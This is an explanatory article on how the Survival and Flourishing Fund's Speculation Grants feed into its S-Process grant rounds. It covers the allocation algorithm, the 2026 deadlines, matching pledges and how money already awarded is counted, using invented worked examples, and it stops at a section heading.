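# How Survival and Flourishing Fund Speculation Grants lead into its S-Process grant rounds

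## The fund, its grant rounds and its fast grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects funding applications from organizations that hope to improve humanity's long-term prospects, recruits people to evaluate them, and recommends to donors which organizations to fund and how much to give. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. Many recipients work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

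In an SFF grant round, a group of evaluators spends months comparing applicants with one another. Alongside the rounds, individuals acting alone can approve faster awards, called Speculation Grants. Since 2024, SFF has normally required applicants to receive a Speculation Grant before being considered in a round.

The fund's grant rounds have grown considerably. The earliest round in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million. The 2024 main round came to $19.86 million, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports recommendations of $34.33 million, against an advance estimate of $10–20 million. The fund estimated $20–40 million for all its 2026 rounds together. The total could exceed that range, since every main round from late 2022 to 2025 finished above its estimate. The second round of 2023 did so only because SFF included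 $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose largest donor was also Tallinn.

### Who recommends and who pays

SFF itself pays nobody. It describes itself in its general FAQ as "not a grantmaking entity", and two other channels carry the money.

Grants to charities mostly go through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor permanently gives the money to the sponsoring charity, then advises it on where to send the money. Because the sponsoring charity owns the money, it does its own checks on recipients and makes the payments. Tallinn's donations fund the account that SFF uses.

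Grants to companies go through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Tallinn is SFC's main client. SFC's grants are "non-dilutive", meaning the recipient gives up no shares. In the 2026 rounds, a company could receive an investment instead of a grant, decided case by case.

SFF warns in its 2025 announcement that some recommendations may never become grants if they prove too difficult or slow to finalize. Any reporting duties come from whoever pays the grant. SFF itself asks for no reports and generally does not follow what grantees do afterwards.

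A recommendation does not bind Tallinn either. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before that year's second round had finished. The round later recommended $223,000 for the same group, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported, but the $1 million grant remained in place. In 2024 SFF also set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants on its own initiative, without proposals. SFF still directed people who wanted to propose a grant to the ordinary application form, which it considered probably the most efficient route.

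### A grant round, step by step

SFF runs its grant rounds using a method it calls the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators, called Recommenders, help allocate the money of a donor, called the Funder.

A round starts with written applications. On an earlier version of the form for charities, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, an organization stated a base amount it was fairly confident of using, a budget for that amount, its other sources of money and, if it wished, a larger "ambitious" request. It also set a minimum grant. If the minimum was $10,000 and the process allocated only $5,000, that $5,000 went to other applicants. The organization could also set a maximum, and any amount allocated above it went to other applicants.

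SFF and the Funder draw up a list of candidates and invite the Recommenders, who change from round to round. The 2025 round had twelve Recommenders, three of whom stayed anonymous. Six sat on a Main Track and three on each of two smaller tracks, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. Under the 2026 rules, Recommenders must at least skim every application that holds a Speculation Grant, but nobody has to evaluate all of them in full, so an application's outcome depends partly on which Recommenders take an interest in it.

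For each application they evaluate, Recommenders enter a marginal value function, a curve showing the value of one more dollar to the applicant at each level of funding it might already have. The first dollars might pay for a salary the project needs to continue, while later ones might add a second office. A simple version is a straight line that starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would do no good.

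Software then turns the curves into a table of grants. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained in 2023, the Recommenders take turns distributing some money, and the algorithm sends each turn's money wherever that Recommender's curves put the highest value. The group then meets to discuss the results. In the 2023 round, the Recommenders chose topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic that seems worthwhile and the most-marked come first. They revise their curves as they change their minds, and the software recalculates the grants. The inputs become final when the last meeting ends.

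The Funder similarly enters a value function for each Recommender, which gives the value of letting that person direct the next dollar, given how much they have already directed. The "simulation" in the name refers to the Funder's ability to see, before deciding, what the grants would be if he trusted one Recommender more and another less. He can then adjust individual amounts by hand, and SFF publishes the outcome.

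### Why one enthusiast can be enough

The turn-taking matters more than it may seem. In this invented example, a Funder has $60,000 to give away in blocks of $10,000. He trusts two Recommenders, Nora and Omar, equally, so they alternate, starting with Nora. Three organizations have applied, and both Recommenders have scored the value of giving each organization a first, second and third block.

| Applicant | Nora's values (1st, 2nd, 3rd block) | Omar's values (1st, 2nd, 3rd block) |
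|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Meadow | 7, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Quarry | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

1. Nora gives a block to Harbor, which she values at 10.
2. Omar gives one to Quarry, at 9.
3. Nora compares Harbor's second block (8) with Meadow's first (7) and picks Harbor again.
4. Omar gives Quarry its second block, at 6. Harbor's next block would be its third, worth only 2 to him, because Nora has already paid for two.
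5. Harbor's third block is worth 6 to Nora, so Meadow's first, at 7, now wins.
6. Omar gives Quarry its third block, at 3.

Quarry ends up with $30,000, Harbor with $20,000 and Meadow with $10,000. Half of the budget has gone to Quarry, which Nora considers worthless. She can't vote against it, but she can argue with Omar in the discussions or hope that the Funder trusts him less. If the Funder gave her four turns and Omar two, Quarry would drop to $20,000 and Harbor would rise to $30,000.

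Averaging the two Recommenders' scores gives a very different answer. If the six blocks went to the highest averages, Harbor would get $30,000, Meadow $20,000 and Quarry only $10,000.

SFF chose the turn-taking result deliberately. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), it wrote that the system generally favors "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited to fund. In one case from the same announcement, two Recommenders publicly disendorsed a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but the institute still received a recommendation of $119,000, all from the three-person Freedom Track.

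Since 2024 SFF has also used some averaging. Its software adds a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the other participants' curves. It accounted for $1.69 million (9%) of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million (10%) of the $34.33 million in 2025. The entire 2024 recommendations for The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000) came from it. Mild approval from many people can therefore win an applicant some money, but strong backing from one person is still the main way to get funded.

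### The Speculators

A Speculation Grant needs even less agreement. One person approves it, and SFF calls that person a Speculator.

The program began in 2022, when SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers with a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka designed the process and its software. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, lists about 40 Speculators with about $20 million between them. The page still had those figures in June 2026, so the current numbers may well be different. SFF puts the typical budget at $400,000 and the average at around $500,000, which suggests that a few Speculators have much more than the rest.

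A Speculator's budget is an entry in a spreadsheet that SFF keeps, and it represents how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. The Speculator never holds the money. The budget grows or shrinks according to how later rounds value the grants.

Tallinn or one of SFF's advisors chooses the Speculators, who may remain anonymous. As of the 2025 update, eighteen had agreed to be listed publicly, including Critch, Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. More than half of the people who could approve a request were therefore unknown to the applicant.

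Speculators are supposed to balance SFF's mission, Tallinn's stated priorities and their own reasoning about what makes a strong grant, which leaves them a lot of discretion. When SFF announced the early grants, it cautioned that they "may or may not align with the long-term vision of SFF", since individuals rather than a committee had picked them. The list includes $150,000 and then $190,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund, but also $30,000 for the Eugene Math Circle and $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society.

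Five of the nine Recommenders who let SFF name them in 2025 also appear on the public list of Speculators: Nate Soares, Bálint Gyevnár, Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz. An applicant gets a second evaluation in the round, but the group doing it may include the person who approved its Speculation Grant.

### Who may apply

The legal form of the applicant matters more than its subject. SFF says in its general FAQ that it targets no specific type of organization and leaves the choice to the Recommenders' judgment. The formal limits are these:

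- Charities can apply from most countries, but not from those that the United States has declared foreign adversaries.
- Projects without charity status of their own need a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money for them.
- Companies can apply from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They must already have incorporated and opened a company bank account. SFF may be able to recommend money for companies elsewhere, probably on stricter terms, such as a firmer commitment to open-source development.
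- Individuals cannot apply on their own. Independent researchers must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they submit.

The last rule still allows individuals to lead funded research through a charity. The 2025 recommendations include $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity, and $202,000 for research led by James Payor through the Good Forever Foundation. Universities and other large organizations can submit several applications to the same round if each comes from a distinct lab or project with its own team, budget and plan. By default, recipients must release the intellectual property from the work under open licenses. SFF makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, as with hardware designed to reveal tampering.

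All of these applicants now fill in the same form, the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which stays open all year. Any Speculator who likes a request can approve a Speculation Grant without persuading anyone else, in principle within a week. This approval normally qualifies the applicant for an S-Process round, where Recommenders compare it with the other applicants admitted. A round takes six to eight months from launch to results, and SFF counts the money already awarded toward whatever the round recommends.

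## The 2026 rounds: how an application gets in

In 2022 and 2023, a Speculation Grant was an optional advance for organizations that applied early, not a requirement for entering a round. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, applications were due on August 30, 2022, and organizations that applied by August 23 could also request part of their money in advance. Each Speculator could approve up to $200,000, though SFF warned that the amount would probably be smaller. SFF planned to pay most of the advances by October 11 and the round's grants by the end of November, so an early applicant might get some money about seven weeks sooner.

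SFF kept this arrangement for both rounds of 2023. The *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* set an early date of January 23 and a deadline of January 30. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* set an early date of June 20 and a deadline of June 27. An organization that missed the early date lost only the advance. One that missed the deadline might still get into the round, since Recommenders could choose to consider late applications.

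The advance became an entry requirement in 2024. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, every applicant had to request a Speculation Grant, and SFF discarded applications that came without a request. Receiving the grant was also a "prerequisite" for the round. Applicants had to complete three forms in a fixed order:

1. A long-form application about the organization.
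2. The rolling application of the time, which had to link to the long form and produced an application ID.
3. A Speculation Grant application, which asked for the ID and links to the other two.

All three were due on July 1, 2024, and Speculators had until July 17 to approve grants. SFF also stopped admitting late applications to the current round but let late applicants receive Speculation Grants, which it had not allowed in 2022.

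In that announcement, SFF gave no reason for the new requirement, but it described Recommenders' time as "a finite resource", so the reason was probably workload. Under the requirement, around 40 Speculators sort through the applications before a dozen Recommenders start work.

By February 2025, according to SFF's description of the program, a single rolling application had replaced the three forms. Applicants used it to request both a Speculation Grant and entry into the next round. SFF kept that system for 2026.

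### The 2026 deadlines

For an application to count in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round, the organization had to apply by April 22 and a Speculator had to approve a grant by May 6.

The two weeks in between give Speculators time to compare applications. A Speculator may prefer to wait until the deadline to see who else has applied, so an applicant who had heard nothing by April 23 still had a chance. Even so, it was better not to leave applying until the last day, because SFF says that submitting early improves the odds of getting a Speculation Grant.

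SFF also opened three smaller theme rounds, each with its own Recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million. One, Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, covers technologies people could use to improve their own bodies and minds. Applicants to a theme round had to file a supplemental form as well as the rolling application.

| Theme round (2026) | Application deadline | Last date for a Speculator's approval |
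|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | June 10 | June 24 |
| Animal Welfare | June 24 | July 8 |
| Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment | July 8 | July 22 |

A Speculator could also send an application to a theme round that the applicant had not chosen. When approving a grant, the Speculator had to indicate whether the Main Round or a particular theme round should consider the application. SFF gives the example of an organization that applies to the Main Round but that the Speculator thinks has a better chance in a theme round.

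This appears to move the application out of the Main Round, although SFF does not say so explicitly. If so, the applicant gains Recommenders who know its field but loses access to the Main Round's twelve Recommenders and estimated $14–28 million. It also waits longer, since SFF planned to announce the Main Round's results in September and the theme rounds' by the end of November.

No Speculators specialized in particular themes, so an animal welfare group had to persuade someone from the same pool that handled everything else. SFF told Speculators to keep the new themes in mind and pointed out that proposals that would not have been funded in past rounds might now be considered.

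### Five things that could happen to an application

Suppose an invented charity, the Alder Institute, applied to the Main Round on April 20, 2026, and a Speculator approved a grant on May 4. Alder would get the grant and become "guaranteed eligible", SFF's term for an application that the round must consider. Recommenders from all three tracks could evaluate Alder's application, but they would only have to skim it, so Alder might still get nothing more from the round.

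If the approval had come on May 8 instead, Alder would still get its grant but would miss the 2026 round, and it would automatically be guaranteed eligibility for the next one. Those four days could delay Alder's entry into a main round by most of a year. The deadline for the 2025 round was May 2, according to the University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to the university's researchers, so recent main rounds have had deadlines ten to twelve months apart. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) also describes the chance of such a late approval as small.

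Suppose Alder applied on April 24, two days late. Its application could not enter the 2026 Main Round, even if a Speculator approved a grant before May 6. It could still receive a Speculation Grant, and the application would wait for the next round. SFF is inconsistent about how late applications reach that round. In one place it calls them "potentially eligible", and in another it says they go forward automatically. Perhaps the application carries over automatically but still needs a Speculation Grant before Recommenders have to look at it.

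If Alder applied on time but no Speculator approved a grant, it would get no money, and no Recommender would have to review its application. SFF notifies these applicants after the last approval date. It doesn't tell them why, since it gives feedback only to organizations recommended for funding in a round.

A Recommender could still add the application to the round without a Speculation Grant by "whitelisting" it, which SFF says is rare. Alder could then receive a recommendation like any other applicant, but it would get no early money while it waited, and the other Recommenders would not have to review its application. Recommenders can whitelist only applications filed on time for the current round, so late applications and those left over from earlier rounds don't qualify. Recommenders can also invite organizations to apply, so one who already wanted to fund Alder could ask it to apply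 before the deadline and then whitelist it, whatever the Speculators thought.

### What "over 95%" means

SFF says that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". Applicants can infer almost nothing about their chances from this figure.

The share of evaluated applications that hold a Speculation Grant mainly shows how seldom an application gets into the round by another route. It doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a grant. Suppose that 1,000 organizations apply, Speculators approve grants for 190 of them, and Recommenders whitelist another 5. The round then evaluates 195 applications, and 190 of those (97%) hold a Speculation Grant, although only 19% of applicants got one. If Speculators had approved 800 grants instead, the share of applicants with a grant would have risen to 80%, but the share of evaluated applications with one would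 have risen only to 99%.

The request for a Speculation Grant is automatic, but a Speculator has to choose to approve the grant. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, wrongly states in its entry for the 2026 rounds that Speculation Grants are "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants".

A second Granted AI entry contains a more serious error, listing June 24, July 8 and July 22 as the application deadlines for the three theme rounds. Those were the last dates for Speculators to approve grants. An organization that relied on them would have applied two weeks late, and SFF accepted no late applications for the theme rounds. The University of Southern California's notice for 2025 listed an expected award of "$400K plus eligibility for an additional grant", but $400K appears to be the typical Speculator's entire budget, not the size of one grant.

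SFF doesn't give an approval rate for Speculation Grants in its 2026 announcement, general FAQ or program description. It also doesn't say how many organizations request them, so applicants can't calculate the rate from the published awards. When applicants ask about their chances, SFF's standard answer is that it doesn't advise on such questions.

### Recipients with no Speculation Grant

In SFF's results tables, nine of the 80 recommendations in 2024 and six of the 88 in 2025 show no Speculation Grant.

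These shares, 11% and 7%, can exceed the 5% implied by the "over 95%" figure because the tables leave out applications that Recommenders evaluated but did not recommend. "Past rounds" presumably means 2024 and 2025, since Speculation Grants were optional before that. For 15 exceptions to be less than 5% of the total, Recommenders must have evaluated more than 300 applications over the two years. The tables list 168 recommendations, so at most about 56% of the evaluated applications got one.

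The exceptions in 2024 had something in common:

| 2024 recipient with no Speculation Grant | Total recommended | Amount from the Fairness Track |
|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | $419,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley (Emma Pierson) | $365,000 | $365,000 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | $326,000 | $326,000 |
| Basis Research Institute | $296,000 | $296,000 |
| JUSTICE | $258,000 | $258,000 |
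| Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab | $163,000 | $163,000 |
| Vanderbilt University | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| History Lab | $27,000 | $0 |
| Foxglove | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The Fairness Track supported only 14 recipients in the whole round, including eight of the nine. Those eight received $1.87 million of the track's $2.26 million, or 83%. The new entry requirement therefore hardly worked as a filter for the Fairness Track, since most of the track's money went to organizations that no Speculator had funded.

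Whitelisting is probably the explanation, since the 2024 rules already allowed Recommenders to evaluate applications that had no Speculation Grant and to invite organizations to apply. The Fairness Track was new that year, while the Speculator program dated from 2022, so the Speculators may have had other interests, and the three Fairness Recommenders could have brought in applicants themselves. But the tables have no column for whitelisting, and SFF mentions "edge cases" without explaining them.

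Missing entries are a less likely explanation, because the Speculation Grants in each table add up to SFF's own total for the year, about $4.8 million in 2024 and $7.7 million in 2025.

By 2025 the connection with the Fairness Track had nearly disappeared. Only $5,000 of the $1.38 million that the six exceptions received that year came from that track. Fairness applicants may have found it easier to get Speculation Grants by then, since two of the track's three Recommenders in 2025 were already Speculators before the round's deadline. All six exceptions had some support from the Freedom Track, but so did 71 of the 88 recipients.

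Of the six recipients without a Speculation Grant, the Civic AI Security Program got the largest recommendation, $600,000. Only 18 of the 82 recipients with a Speculation Grant got a larger one. The other five were the Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000), OAISIS ($251,000), Compassion in Machine Learning ($83,000), an algorithm design project at the Agent Foundations Field Network ($79,000) and the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities ($166,000). The last two may not have needed whitelisting, because each belongs to an organization with another project in the same table that held a Speculation Grant, and SFF may have let one grant cover both.

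## The 2025 results: how money already awarded is counted

The other 82 recipients in the 2025 table already had a Speculation Grant when the round finished. The round's recommendation is the total that an organization should receive from the round, including any Speculation Grants. If an applicant got $Y in Speculation Grants and the round recommends $Z, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends a further payment of $(Z − Y), or nothing if Y is larger. The applicant therefore ends up with the larger of the two amounts.

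Four recipients from 2025 show how this works:

| Recipient | Speculation Grant (Y) | Round's recommendation (Z) | Further amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $95,000 | $2,035,000 | $1,940,000, including a $500,000 Matching Pledge | $2,035,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 | $520,000 |
| METR | $120,000 | $548,000 | $428,000, all of it a Matching Pledge | $548,000 |

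The Speculation Grant gave the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, $95,000 early and got its application into the round, but didn't increase its total. The Secure AI Project is the only one of the four whose Speculation Grant increased its total, by $137,000.

Most of the 82 recipients were in the same position as the AI Futures Project. The round recommended a further amount for 72, an amount equal to the early money for three, and less than the early money for seven.

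At least one of the three exact matches looks deliberate. The Millennium Project's Speculation Grant and recommendation were both $15,950, while every other recommendation in the table is a multiple of $1,000. SFF doesn't explain the match, but perhaps the applicant had asked for no more than that, or Tallinn adjusted the figure by hand.

The further amount also comes later. SFF says most organizations receive a Speculation Grant within a month of approval, so an organization approved in early May in the 2026 Main Round could expect the grant by June. SFF expected the further amount to go out between the September announcement and the end of the year, and theme-round money by the end of March 2027.

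SFF's guarantee comes with a warning that a Speculation Grant can hurt the reputation of both the recipient and the Speculator if it is evaluated poorly in the round. SFF publishes both amounts side by side for each listed recipient, so anyone can compare them.

### Matching Pledges

METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, could receive up to another $428,000 after its Speculation Grant through a Matching Pledge. This is a promise by the Funder to match outside donations made by a set date, at a set rate and up to a maximum. METR's rate was 1x, so Tallinn would give one dollar for each dollar that METR raised by September 30, 2026. If METR had raised only $200,000, it would have received $200,000 of the pledge, and its total from the round would have been $320,000 instead of $548,000.

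SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 and kept them for 2026. It wants its recipients to have more donors and to depend less on the S-Process. Applicants could take some or all of their funding as a pledge, and they picked the deadline and a rate between 0.25x and 4x. In return, the S-Process software increased their evaluations to reflect the value of the outside money they would have to raise.

The rate makes a large difference to how hard a pledge is to collect:

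| Recipient | Maximum pledge | Rate | Outside donations needed for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,392,000 | 1x | $1,392,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2,784,000 |
| METR | $428,000 | 1x | $428,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3x | $90,000 |

An organization might choose 0.25x because a lower rate requires more outside money and so presumably gets a bigger boost from the software. One that already expects to raise several million dollars gives up little by accepting this rate, but a small group with few donors could be unable to collect most of the pledge.

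The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 29 pledges in 2025, worth up to $8.83 million in all. To collect the full amount, the organizations would have had to raise about $15.4 million in outside donations, including $9.1 million for the four that chose a 0.25x matching rate. For 12 of the 29, including METR, the pledge was all that remained of the award after the Speculation Grant. The last deadlines passed on September 30, 2026. SFF's table doesn't show how much each organization collected.

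Some of the early money was conditional too. SFF's breakdown of the 2025 total includes $0.88 million in Speculation Grants, 11% of all those in the table, that recipients could collect only by raising matching donations. SFF doesn't say which organizations held these conditional grants. They were probably among the 12 that took the rest of their funding as a pledge, since those 12 had $1.05 million in Speculation Grants. If METR held one, some or all of its $120,000 may have depended on outside donations.

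### What the totals include

SFF's 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, and SFF expected recipients to get $34.92 million. The extra $0.59 million is money awarded early, beyond what the round recommended.

The individual entries agree with these figures. The 82 Speculation Grants add up to $7,672,101. Of this, $7,082,190 counted toward the recommendations, and the remaining $589,911 went to seven recipients:

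| 2025 recipient | Speculation Grant | Recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
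| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

These sums cover the 88 entries in SFF's table. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 89 recommended organizations. SFF warns that it may add recommendations or change their details after publication, which could explain the difference.

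The $34.33 million recommended in 2025 includes about $7.08 million in Speculation Grants that recipients already held or had been promised, and $8.83 million in Matching Pledges. The remaining $18.42 million, or 54%, was new money with no matching condition. In 2024, before Matching Pledges existed, the equivalent figure was $15.02 million out of $19.01 million, or 79%. The recommended total rose by 81% between the two years, but new money without a matching condition rose by only 23%.

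The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results otherwise follow the same accounting:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed recipients with a Speculation Grant | 71 | 82 |
| Total of their Speculation Grants | $4.83 million | $7.67 million |
| Median Speculation Grant | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Counted toward recommendations | $3.99 million | $7.08 million |
| Excess over recommendations | $0.85 million | $0.59 million |
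| Total recommended | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |
| Total including the excess | $19.86 million | $34.92 million |

Speculation Grants covered about 21% of the money recommended in both 2024 and 2025. The excess fell from 18% of the early money in 2024 to 8% in 2025, mostly because of one grant. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University had a Speculation Grant of $480,000, and the round recommended $32,000. Without that grant, the 2024 excess would have been 9%, so the fall is weak evidence that Speculators became better at predicting the round.

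Both years' figures also understate how much Speculation Grants exceeded the round's recommendations. An applicant that gets a Speculation Grant but no recommendation keeps the grant, but SFF's totals don't include that money.

Many applicants probably received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. Of the 300 or more applications that Recommenders seem to have evaluated in 2024 and 2025, over 285 had Speculation Grants, but the tables list only 153 recipients that had one. That leaves at least 130 applications with a grant but no recommendation. If each received only $10,000, the smallest Speculation Grant in either table, the total would be $1.3 million, nearly as much as the published excess for both years together.

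Comparisons over a longer period need some care, because SFF has run one round in some years and two in others. These are the yearly totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with the 2025 figure from that year's results:

| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.01 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.45 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.37 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.06 million |
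| 2023 | 2 | $42.29 million |
| 2024 | 2 | $23.96 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.92 million |

The 2025 round was the largest single round in this period, but the total for 2023 was larger when the money from Lightspeed Grants is included. The 2024 total includes $4.1 million from a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a type of hardware safeguard for AI.

### What carries over to the next round

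When a Speculation Grant comes too late for one round, as in the Alder Institute example, SFF deducts it from the amount recommended in the next. If Alder's late grant was $40,000 and the next recommendation was $100,000, Alder would get a further $60,000.

The rules are less clear about an organization that is already in a round and gets a second Speculation Grant after the cutoff, say in July. SFF's program description, last updated in February 2025, counts all the Speculation Grants an organization receives before the round closes. Under the 2026 rules, grants approved after the cutoff are carried over to the next round. The 2026 rules presumably apply, because they are newer and more specific. Which rule applies could affect how much the organization receives, because the July grant can't be deducted from anything if the next round recommends no money for the organization.

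The Secure AI Project's $137,000 excess from 2025, by contrast, shouldn't reduce a later recommendation. After a round, SFF marks the deduction as settled, and it "does not carry forward to future rounds".

The Effective Institutions Project provides a test of this rule. In 2024, its Speculation Grant of $210,000 exceeded its recommendation of $145,000 by $65,000. In 2025, it had a new Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a recommendation of $378,000. It got a Matching Pledge of $358,000, the difference between the two 2025 amounts. If SFF had also deducted the 2024 excess, the pledge would have been $293,000.

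The test covers only SFF's arithmetic. Recommenders could still have noticed the project's earlier funding and valued further money less, which would have lowered the $378,000 itself. The project also had to raise $1.43 million in outside donations by March 31, 2026 to collect the full pledge, because its rate was 0.25x.

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute also had an excess in both years. Their results can't be used to test the rule, because their 2025 Speculation Grants were already larger than their 2025 recommendations, so the further amount would have been zero either way. But the rule can matter a lot over time. Over the two years, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $495,000 in Speculation Grants, while the rounds recommended a total of $138,000. A group that Speculators like much more than Recommenders do can therefore stay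 well funded, as long as Speculators keep approving new grants.

### Overlaps with other donors in 2023

The formula gets more complicated when money comes from more than one program. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants ran their processes at the same time, with similar applicants. SFF explained that Lightspeed's amounts were fixed first, and that SFF used them as inputs to avoid giving too much to organizations that had applied to both.

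Lightspeed awarded Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, $493,000 in two tranches, $438,000 and then $55,000. Orthogonal also had a $275,000 Speculation Grant. In its own round, SFF recommended nothing for the group.

SFF counted the $275,000 Speculation Grant against the second Lightspeed tranche and the round's recommendation, but not against the first tranche. Orthogonal kept the Speculation Grant and lost the $55,000 second tranche because the grant was larger. With the $438,000 first tranche, its total was $713,000. If SFF had counted the grant against the whole Lightspeed award, the total would have been $493,000. SFF doesn't say why it treated the tranches differently, though Lightspeed may already have committed the first one.

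The same results show how SFF counted a Speculation Grant in a round with two Funders. The second Funder was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $769,000, while the round recommended only $60,000 from Tallinn. Tallinn had already paid for a $577,000 Speculation Grant to the centre. SFF compared that grant only with Tallinn's $60,000, so the centre kept the whole $577,000 and also got the institute's $769,000. SFF doesn't state this directly, but its published excess for the round, $2.51 million, adds up only if it made the comparison this way. Tallinn has been the only Funder in the main rounds since then, so the question hasn't come up again, but SFF says that others might join.

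## Applying between rounds: the Speculator's incentives and the applicant's wait

An organization that applies in December 2026 should first check SFF's website or newsletter for an announcement of a 2027 round. SFF doesn't appear to have announced one by the first week of December. The application form is open anyway, but until the next round starts, only the Speculators can approve a request made through it.

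### From December to the next round

Suppose the Alder Institute, the invented charity from the 2026 examples, applies on December 7, 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, but sets no deadline for a decision. After approval, a charity typically gets its money within about 20 business days, unless checks by the donor-advised fund add one to three months. For a company, the checks before payment can take one to three months.

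| Step | Likely date for Alder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about the Speculation Grant | Late December to early January, possibly much later | SFF's usual reply time |
| Payment, if a Speculator approves on January 7 | Early February 2027 | About 20 business days |
| Payment, if the checks are slow | March to early May 2027 | One to three months more |
| Launch of the next main round | January to March 2027 | Estimate |
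| Application deadline for that round | April or early May 2027 | Estimate |
| Results of that round | September or October 2027 | Estimate |

The last three rows are guesses based on earlier years. The main-round deadlines were July 1, 2024, May 2, 2025 and April 22, 2026. The first was an extension, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024). In 2026, SFF planned to announce results about five months after the deadline. Since a round takes six to eight months from launch to results, a September announcement implies a launch between January and March. SFF could easily choose different dates for 2027.

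If the estimates are right, Alder could have its Speculation Grant seven or eight months before the round decides whether to recommend anything more.

A refusal could take much longer to arrive than an approval. SFF notifies unsuccessful applicants once the Speculation Grant deadline for the current round has passed, so Alder might not get a definite no until May 2027 and could infer very little from hearing nothing in February.

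By the time Recommenders read the application, its budget and staff list could be months out of date. Alder can correct both by editing the form through the link in the confirmation email.

### How a Speculator gets budget back

Alder's chances in December depend on whether a Speculator wants to commit part of a limited budget that early. SFF records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", which it later converts into new budget for the Speculator, according to how the next round values the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates this with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who starts with $200,000:

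1. Alice recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant, which leaves her with $150,000. It also records a $50,000 deduction against Beta's next recommendation and an impact future for Alice.
2. The next round recommends a total for Beta. Tallinn pays whatever part of it exceeds $50,000, and SFF closes the deduction.
3. The S-Process software runs again in an "evaluation mode", using the Recommenders' estimates to value the $50,000. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn funds in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts for that much or less. Beta's $50,000 comes to $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.
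4. Tallinn chooses a total amount for topping up all the Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. In this example, he chooses three times the combined value, so Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.
5. Alice's new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if the Recommenders value her grant at $16,667, a third of its cost. If they consider it worthless, she is left with $150,000. If they consider every dollar of it as good as the best dollar in the round, she ends up with $300,000.

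Alice is also competing with the other Speculators. Suppose Tallinn sets aside $6 million and all the grants together are worth $2 million, which gives the multiplier of 3. If the others had chosen better and the combined value were $3 million, the multiplier would fall to 2. Alice would then get $66,000 for the same grant, and her budget would be $216,000. The program grows if Tallinn sets aside more than the Speculators gave out, and shrinks if he sets aside less.

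SFF describes all of this as its default procedure and says it may change the details considerably if problems appear.

### Why an open round helps

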